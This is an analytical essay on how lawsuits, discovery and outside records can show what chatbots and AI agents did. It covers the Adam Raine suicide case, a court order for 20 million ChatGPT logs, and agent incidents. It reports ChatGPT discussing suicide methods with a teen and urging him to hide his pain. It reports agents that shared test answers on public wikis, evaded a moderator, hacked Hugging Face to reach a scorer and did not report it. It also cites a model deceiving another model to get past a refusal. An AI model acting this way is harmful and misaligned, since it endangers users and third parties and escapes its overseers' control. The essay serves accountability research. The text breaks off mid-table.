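Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Adam had begun using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. In December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By March it was describing his messages as suicidal ideation, but it kept discussing methods with him. ChatGPT also told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother about his pain. His father told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT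 had spent months "coaching him towards suicide" (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*).

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death, Claims Journal (2025) reports. Adam had told the chatbot about serious risk factors that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission and getting around its safety measures.

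Both sides rely on the same conversations, and partly on the same events. The family's lawyers quote Adam's description of trying to get his mother to notice that something was wrong. OpenAI treats messages like this as evidence that the people around him missed his distress. The lawyers emphasise ChatGPT's reply that her silence "feels like confirmation of your worst fears".

In another exchange, the lawyers replace one of ChatGPT's replies with a bracketed note saying that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. Adam then said that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered his question. Shortly before, ChatGPT had offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, so the messages, read in order, suggest that Adam got the excuse from ChatGPT. OpenAI could still count the missing reply as one of the times ChatGPT tried to help, and treat Adam's claim about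 a character as a user evading a safeguard.

### Counting the same messages

Each side also supports its story with figures:

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | Adam's mentions of suicide | The family's lawyers |
| 1,275 | ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | The family's lawyers |
| 377 | Messages that OpenAI's safety classifier flagged for self-harm | The family's lawyers |
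| 74 | ChatGPT's warnings against suicide | *The Washington Post*, with material from the family's lawyers |
| More than 100 | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people | OpenAI |

The lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. But its 1,275 mentions probably include the referrals to suicide hotlines that OpenAI cites in its defence, and chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users. The count shows how much of the conversation concerned suicide, but not whether Adam or ChatGPT kept bringing it up.

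The lawyers also describe an "unmistakable" escalation, from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Adam's use of ChatGPT grew just as fast, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. If "chats" here means messages, the classifier flagged roughly 1% of them at both times. The weekly total is still a better guide than the percentage to whether someone should have stepped in, because 20 such messages a week from a teenager are alarming no matter how many others he sends.

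The *Post*'s count of 74, reported in Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult may count as a referral without being a warning against suicide. The *Post* was also not working independently of the family. Currier (2025) quotes its explanation that the Raines' lawyers had shared an analysis of the account with it. Neither count covers what else was in the same messages, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and dangerous information together.

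### What the parties put under seal

OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. It filed the transcripts with the court under seal to supply the missing context. At first, outsiders could not read even its answer to the complaint. Gizmodo noted that NBC News and Bloomberg had reported on the answer without linking to it, and that it was not yet on the court's website. Readers had to rely on journalists' excerpts from the answer, which included only selected quotations from the sealed records.

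In December OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision. According to the *Post*, the full conversations were still not public late that month.

The family's willingness to open most of the record is only mild evidence that they don't expect it to vindicate OpenAI, because they may expect readers to remember the worst messages whatever the rest contains. OpenAI's choice to file under seal is even weaker evidence, because the transcripts contain a child's account of his mental health and OpenAI would have drawn severe criticism for publishing them.

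### Where the case stands in late 2026

Raine is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 the San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) put them on hold until a judge was assigned, over the Raines' objection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

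In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The court was still organising the lawyers almost a year after the Raines sued, so a jury is unlikely to see the chat logs soon.

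By coordinating, lawyers could eventually produce better evidence about the model. With logs from many users, they can check whether ChatGPT responded to them in similar ways, which a single case cannot show. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes one message to compare, which ChatGPT sent to Zane Shamblin, 23, on the morning of his death and which reads like a farewell. But all of these cases are in court because they ended badly. To estimate how often ChatGPT failed people in a crisis, the lawyers would also need logs from people it helped, and only OpenAI has those in large numbers.

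### Logs that the plaintiffs did not have

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. The Raines could at least open their son's phone, but Adams was not a party to the conversations that her estate blames for her death.

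The estate had to rely largely on conversations that Soelberg showed in videos he posted online. It says OpenAI declined to give it the full history. The public chats show ChatGPT agreeing that people were conspiring against him, but contain no discussion of killing his mother. An outsider can't tell whether no such discussion took place or Soelberg never posted it. He was also selecting what to show, and presumably chose replies that he thought proved him right.

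Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the cases overlapped too little, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. The state and federal courts can therefore both decide what OpenAI must disclose about Soelberg's conversations.

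Courts can act much faster. That same month, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, about a week after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She claimed to be in immediate danger, which a dead person's estate cannot do. The order did not make the logs public.

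### Twenty million logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The largest known order for chat logs comes from a copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT writes for ordinary users. Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) describes the dispute as possibly the first significant test of whether litigants can obtain an AI system's logs.

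Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by an AI model, gives the sequence of events. The publishers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI proposed 20 million, then later tried to narrow this to conversations that matched keyword searches for the publishers' works. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

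OpenAI's keyword filter would have made the sample much less useful for measuring how often something happens, because a search for copied articles discards the ordinary conversations needed for comparison. An unfiltered random sample of this size can also reveal rare behaviour. If a model did something in one conversation in a million (a hypothetical rate), 20 million conversations should contain about 20 examples.

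To protect users, OpenAI must remove identifying details from the logs, and the protective order restricts who can read them. Neither measure is perfect, since people reveal a lot about themselves in what they write. The protections also limit what anyone can learn about a model, because the publishers' lawyers cannot publish the sample or hand it to safety researchers. And if the sample doesn't link conversations from the same user, it would break up a history like Adam Raine's, in which the important changes took place over months.

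### What the company knew

Courts in these cases mostly consider the company's conduct and its product, and seldom the model's aims. The Raines' main claims are design defect, failure to warn and negligence. Under strict product liability, they can win by showing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which a jury could decide without considering whether ChatGPT meant anything by its replies.

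*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its assurances that its products were safe. Families of shooting victims accuse the company of doing nothing about a user it should have stopped. Edelson PC (2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police in that case.

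A company's internal records can show what it knew about a flaw, and when, better than the chats can. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Adam's conversations can show that the safeguards failed, but not when OpenAI learned that they might. His family's lawyers had to look for clues in public documents. The system card for GPT-5 reports how often GPT-4o, the model Adam used, refused to give instructions for self-harm. It scored 100% when testers sent a single message and 73.5% in longer exchanges. OpenAI published the lower figure almost four months after Adam died, so it shows that the company could have found the problem earlier, but not that it did. Dated test records would show when OpenAI found it. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs will probably ask for them.

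Internal records could also test the lawyers' explanation. They point out that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the "disallowed content" in its published rules for ChatGPT, and that Adam's use then rose sharply. But his distress was growing at the same time, which could also explain the increase. Training records would show whether and when OpenAI retrained GPT-4o to follow the new rules, which the published rules don't show.

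Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% for self-harm on OpenAI's classifier and 23 scored above 90%. These scores may not show what OpenAI knew, because the lawyers do not explain in the complaint how they obtained them. OpenAI offers its classifier to outside programmers, so the lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what its systems recorded at the time or whether any employee saw it. OpenAI's original records would show both, as well as what score was supposed to trigger a response.

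The last photograph Adam sent, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk. If OpenAI's live system gave the same result, it did not detect the danger in that image. That would weaken the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger, but support the claim that it did not design its safeguards carefully.

Lawsuits may eventually give outsiders access to records of the agent incidents too. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If that claim reaches discovery, Iowa's lawyers could ask for the prompt and the messages that OpenAI left out of its technical report.

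### What the chats show about the model

The Raine chats best support one part of an intent claim, that the model represented the harm. ChatGPT named Adam's suicidal ideation in its own words, and on his last night it wrote "I know what you're asking". But these messages show only what it represented in those replies. The lawyers write that ChatGPT answered an earlier question despite having "the full history" of his suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's memory feature saved some details about him, including his age, but the chats don't show which saved details and earlier messages were in the model's input for each reply.

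The chats also record what happened over seven months. They show that ChatGPT kept engaging with Adam, but not how it would have behaved if something had blocked it, because, according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

Evidence of a goal is much weaker. The lawyers argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking, and many of the replies they quote invite Adam to continue. But a model that had merely learned to be agreeable and comforting would write the same things. The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault. The quoted chats don't identify the exact version that wrote each reply, so they can't settle whether the versions Adam used had it.

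ChatGPT advised Adam to hide his feelings from his mother, which may be the most damaging thing in the complaint. This could be mistaken for concealment by ChatGPT, but ChatGPT did not hide its own conduct from him or from OpenAI.

Discovery cannot supply hidden reasoning in this case, because GPT-4o answers without first writing a chain of thought. It may supply such reasoning in suits over newer models that do write one. The chats also cannot show what ChatGPT would have written if, for example, Adam had given his age more often or the February rule change had never happened. That would require reruns of the same version with the same saved memories and system prompt, and a court would probably have to order OpenAI to provide those reruns.

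Anyone with the complete, timestamped logs could test OpenAI's claim that its safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, without rerunning the conversations. If the claim is right, a count should show that ChatGPT recommended help less often late in a long conversation, and more often again when Adam started a new one. The published excerpts are not enough for this test because they leave out most of the replies.

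## Records held by victims, websites and users

A lawyer who wants a chatbot's conversations may have to ask a court for them, because the developer often holds the only full copy. Agents that act on outside systems leave evidence in more places. When an agent opens a web page, the website's server usually logs the time, the page and the network address the request came from. If the agent posts a message, the website stores the text. Wikis also tend to keep old versions of their pages, so people can often read a post after someone has deleted it.

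Developers don't choose which records held by victims, websites and users outsiders see. In September 2026, four researchers used such records to reveal that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on a German wiki.

### The agents on DseWiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. With so little human activity, almost any burst of edits was suspicious.

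The researchers had started looking for agents on the internet after the attack on Hugging Face. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* identifies them. Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit also known as the Nightingale Collective. Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, and Spencer Kitts were its contractors. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, joined them.

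*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how investigators found the agents' posts. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to when it was only supposed to read, and its suggestions included old wikis. They found the posts in late August and published their report on 4 September.

A moderator had deleted many of the pages by then, so the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They got the network addresses behind the edits from public server logs. They put the rebuilt pages and their data online.

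The agents were doing timed tasks that required web lookups. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they passed one another answers and links, and some tried to predict the next questions. They also exchanged ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and set up pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end.

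| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts cleaning up |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| 21 June | Someone on OpenAI's own network visits the wiki |
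| 22 June | The agents stop editing |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits on a different topic |

News reports gave different totals for the posts, mostly because they counted different things:

- More than 15,000 is the number of edits on DseWiki in the first news story, by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.
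- About 17,000 is the number of posts on DseWiki in later coverage of the published report.
- About 18,000 is the number of posts on all the sites in the report, which included PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org.

Some journalists applied the largest figure to DseWiki alone, as Ars Technica did in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). None of the figures is a count of agents. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, but one agent could have used several names, or several could have shared one.

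### How the researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

A wiki's records don't directly identify the company that runs an agent, so the researchers had to combine several clues, each of which could have had another explanation.

| Clue | What the researchers found | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names | About half the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26" | Anyone can type any name, and a model can be wrong about who made it |
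| Network addresses | About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses | Many other organisations rent computers from Azure |
| Visits | Someone on OpenAI's San Francisco network browsed the wiki in the way a person would | An employee came across the site by chance |
| Timing | The editing stopped the day after those visits began | The task was due to end then anyway |

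The Azure addresses add little evidence about who ran the agents. If a third of the other organisations capable of running such agents would also have used Azure (an invented figure), the addresses have a likelihood ratio of about 3. The ratio would be much the same for 100 edits as for 17,000, because all the edits reflect a single choice of cloud service.

The visits are much better evidence because they began almost eleven weeks before the report was published and gave OpenAI's staff an obvious reason to look at the wiki. It is hard to see why anyone at OpenAI would have looked at a dormant German programming site in June, the day before a run of thousands of edits stopped, unless the company was connected with the agents.

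The researchers called their attribution an educated guess, and Ars Technica reports that OpenAI later confirmed it. The confirmation is encouraging for this way of identifying agents, but few other cases are likely to include a visit from the developer's own network.

### When OpenAI knew

The researchers inferred from the visits that OpenAI had found out about the agents by 21 June and probably shut them down the next day (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). Clark co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but he is quoting the report directly.

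This is a reasonable reading, but the log shows only that someone on OpenAI's network looked at the wiki, not who that was or whom they told. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. "Weeks" before 4 September could mean August or June, so the log is better evidence of the date, though the anonymous sources are better evidence that the news reached people with authority.

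The last flurry of edits in July is harder to explain. OpenAI may have stopped one group of agents and missed another, but only its records could show whether this happened.

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the incident, which would help show whether it met the EU's reporting rules. Its statement after the Reuters story did not say what it had known or when, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

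### What OpenAI disputed

Before the report came out, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report. It still rejected some specific claims.

Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison called this denial "quite narrow". It does not address any resistance from people outside the legal team, or any resistance to investigating the broader pattern.

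OpenAI also disagreed with Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, who thought the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking. Outsiders can judge this dispute more easily than most disputes because the posts are public. OpenAI said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report about it.

When OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, it said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" but had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach. It added that it was still notifying others its models had affected in less significant ways. Outsiders therefore knew there were more cases, but not how many there were or where they had happened.

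### More sites within days

The researchers published their data, which let other people continue the search. Willison turned the data into a database that anyone could query. Within hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers, who called their online group Swarmchasers, soon traced likely agents to at least 14 websites.

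Other counts from the same week are a little lower. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes a Reuters story that puts the figure at more than ten, based on data from six sets of investigators. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes several of the finds:

- On a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July.
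- On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.
- Agents collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to get crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, and the agents did not break into a private database.
- Vanderbilt University's public web statistics showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. In the process they had written their crime-data queries, and someone's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

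The evidence for these sites is weaker than for DseWiki. Most of the volunteers' finds were a handful of posts, much of the material had no independent confirmation, and most of the sites had no established link to any company. Matches in names and phrases also became less reliable as evidence once the data was public, because a prankster could copy them. Posts that a website dated before 4 September are therefore much more convincing than later ones.

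The method is also biased towards finding agents like those already known. Another company's agents might use different names and phrases, and a search for those used by OpenAI's agents would miss them. The long list of sites linked to OpenAI therefore does not show that its rivals' agents behaved better.

Later investigators found agents by examining services that fetch or archive web pages on request and keep public records of those requests. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the AI lab Transluce and other organisations, describes about 30,000 requests that may have come from agents. They included three attempts to hack providers of public data, one of them an Australian government institute. The researchers separated stronger from weaker evidence, linked only "some of this activity" to agents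 that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and released their data.

A week later, the same team reported failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). They found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information. According to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, the security company Asymmetric traced activity on 55 websites between March and September and found that most of the data was public.

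### Victims' own investigations

Hugging Face published its forensic account of the July attack before OpenAI released its technical report, so readers could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's.

A victim's account can establish what an intruder did on the victim's systems and when. If OpenAI had left out a step that Hugging Face recorded, comparing the two accounts could have exposed the omission. A victim's account can also help test hypothetical claims, such as OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm in time. Hugging Face's records can show when the breach happened, but OpenAI still has to supply the time at which the alarm would have been raised.

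Hugging Face could not confirm the agents' motives. It would have been hard to guess from the servers they broke into that the agents were interested in OpenAI's scoring program, because an agent stealing data can look much like a human criminal. A victim may also exaggerate an attack's sophistication to protect its reputation.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records after the reports about other sites. On 5 October it announced that agents had edited its wikis without approval and tried to misuse a note-taking tool it hosts. It also published a list of the edits. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

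The Wikimedia Foundation found that agents had written notes about their tasks in the note-taking tool but did not seem to have used them to coordinate. It also found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. These findings deserve more weight than similar ones from OpenAI would, because Wikimedia was complaining about having to clean up after the agents and had little reason to play down their behaviour.

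Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that Wikimedia said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, but the headline of Greig's story simply calls them OpenAI agents. Anyone collecting such cases should check the original statement, because a cautious attribution can easily become a firm one when others repeat it.

The foundation also complained about how much effort the investigation had taken, and pointed out that many websites could not afford one. A teacher who runs a chemistry wiki, for example, is unlikely to have a security team. Victims' records will therefore tend to come from large organisations, even though agents trying to write unnoticed may prefer small, neglected sites.

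### Transcripts that users post online

Users also hold records that developers don't control, and some of them post their conversations online when a model does something alarming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, analysed more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They proceeded in four steps:

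1. They searched X for combinations of terms related to AI and to scheming, and kept only posts that contained an image or a public link to a chatbot conversation.
2. They screened out posts that did not report a relevant incident.
3. They scored each remaining report out of nine for how clearly the evidence suggested scheming or related behaviour, and kept those that scored at least five.
4. They merged reports that described the same incident.

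Shaffer Shane and colleagues' total of 698 includes "scheming-related" behaviour as well as scheming, although Common Dreams describes it as "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". Scheming-related behaviour may be misaligned or covert without being both, so an agent that openly ignored an instruction could qualify.

In one of the cases, a user asked Claude Code to transcribe a YouTube video, and it asked Google's Gemini for help. When Gemini refused, Claude said that the user had a hearing impairment, and Gemini complied. If that was untrue, Claude deceived another model, but it did so to get the user what they had asked for, so it was hardly working against them. To judge its intent, an outsider would need to know what the user had told Claude about their hearing and whether they had asked it to get past the refusal.

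Conversations shared through a public link are more trustworthy than screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that nobody can doctor a conversation behind a public link, and these links also tend to show more of the conversation. But a link may not reveal instructions the user saved in their account settings. A screenshot is easier to fake, and even a real one can leave out an earlier message in which the user told the model to misbehave. The researchers include screenshots because they can show agents working outside a chat window and users often add an explanation.

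Users also choose what to post, and they are more likely to post on X about a model that seems to be scheming against them than about a routine success. The researchers' search terms favour posts by users who already thought the model was scheming. The 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this is not the rate at which models scheme, because the transcripts came from a search for scheming and nobody knows how many ordinary conversations went unposted.

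The trend may be more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But more people may also have started letting agents work on their files, which gives models more chances to do something alarming. If, hypothetically, the number of such people had tripled, incidents per person would have risen only about 1.6-fold.

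Bordoloi criticises the study for relying more on alarming language than on its data. He has a point about the word "scheming", which suggests planning that many of the incidents may lack. But the data can support the more modest claim that some behaviour researchers had seen only in experiments also happens in ordinary use. A few authentic transcripts are enough to show this, regardless of how users chose them.

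The study also doesn't depend on what companies disclose, unlike much of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. A user can post a transcript from any model, including one whose developer publishes nothing.

### What outside records can prove about intent

Records like these are most useful when a developer has said too little. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The answer came from the wiki's edit history instead. Outside records can also correct dates. The first public accounts suggested that the agents' misbehaviour began in July, but the wiki showed that it had begun by May. Cable and colleagues later found evidence of it from 6 March, and possible traces from as early as November 2025.

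Showing that nothing happened is harder, because some websites keep no logs or delete them after a while, and agents may remove the evidence themselves. Smalley reports that Asymmetric found signs that agents had used unusual tactics to erase records. Logs that show no agent activity are therefore only modest evidence that agents stayed away.

The most unusual evidence from DseWiki is the agents' messages to one another. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who had reviewed some of them, told Reuters that they resembled "some sort of underground network". OpenAI did not choose which of these posts readers see, as it did with the excerpts of reasoning in its summary of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers published the whole set they had recovered, so readers can check how typical a striking quotation is. For example, Ars Technica mentions that agents called themselves a "swarm", but they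 did so in only three of about 18,000 posts.

The posts are good evidence for some parts of a claim about intent. The agents shared answers under time pressure, so they likely wanted to succeed at their tasks. They also persisted when a moderator interfered. On 19 June one of them warned that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and pointed others to a backup page. This agent had noticed the moderator's deletions and was acting to defeat them.

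Evidence that the agents knew they were breaking a rule is weaker. They discussed ways around restrictions, so they knew that something was blocking them. But the posts do not include the prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the agents were also instructed to respect those restrictions. An agent might have treated them as part of the puzzle. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted the agents to write on the open internet, which is surely right, but OpenAI may not have told the agents that.

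Without the prompt, outsiders disagreed about what the task was. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities, while Willison and Clark described a web research task. In a hacking test, sharing ways past restrictions would have been much closer to what the agents were asked to do. The posts fit web research better, since many concern public statistics. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, likewise reports that the agents Transluce studied were doing routine tasks.

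The evidence of concealment is also ambiguous. Reuters reported that the agents had discussed how to evade detection, but they could have been hiding from OpenAI, from the wiki's moderator or from websites that block automated visitors. The backup pages were clearly a response to the moderator. The agents also posted thousands of messages in public, often under names that included OpenAI's, which makes it less likely that they were trying to keep a secret from the company.

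Outsiders can't rerun the agents to see whether a clear instruction not to write would have stopped them. They also don't know how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the models where to look. If so, agents might have gone straight to the wiki without ever seeing its address in a prompt, and they would have met there more because of training than because any agent planned it.

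OpenAI could resolve much of this by matching the posts to its own transcripts, if it still has them, since both should have timestamps. The transcript of the agent that warned about the deletions should show what OpenAI had told the agent about writing to websites, and perhaps whom the agent thought it was hiding from.

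## Outside investigators given access inside a company

OpenAI let three outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack match agents' messages to the company's transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026 and published their findings on 26 August. They could read the agents' raw reasoning, which Hugging Face's servers could not record.

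### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

On 29 July Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
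7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The question is sensible, but a "yes" answer shifts some of the blame from the model to the test. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which might have helped readers judge where the behaviour came from.

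METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which Wijk and colleagues estimate was worth about $400,000.

### The course of the attack

The agents were taking a test in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

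| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to OpenAI's internal store of software packages |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage, and OpenAI replaces the store, which wipes the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, eventually running tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up what becomes the main message board |
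| 9 July | Another agent with the same task and a larger budget takes over its notes and starts assigning work to others |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent gains the ability to run commands there, and the attack spreads |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators |
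| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% joined.

Many agents stopped together on 12 July and none had discussed running out of budget, so the investigators think some outside process stopped the coordinators. Nobody knows whether the agents would have found a way to cheat if they had continued.

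### What the agents knew

Like OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues don't reproduce the prompt, but they describe its most important part. The instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw, and stated that any other approach would fail.

The agents' reasoning shows that at least some of them understood this. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. This counts against an explanation like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7, that the model had assumed a real company was part of its exercise.

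The investigators scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of remark, so the scan can't show what proportion of the 700 agents knew they were out of bounds. But agents in those transcripts often wrote such remarks.

Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent decided not to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. In the clearest case of restraint, an agent thought of emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agents could therefore recognise and keep to one ethical limit while ignoring a more serious one.

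Wijk and colleagues also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the misbehaviour. They found three to six, and none of them reported it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report but did not look for one.

### How the investigation changed the account of the motive

The investigators found that the agents seemed to be motivated more by an interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, than by stealing test solutions, the goal The Decoder reported in July. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They also had a way to generate the required answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

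To examine the motives, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
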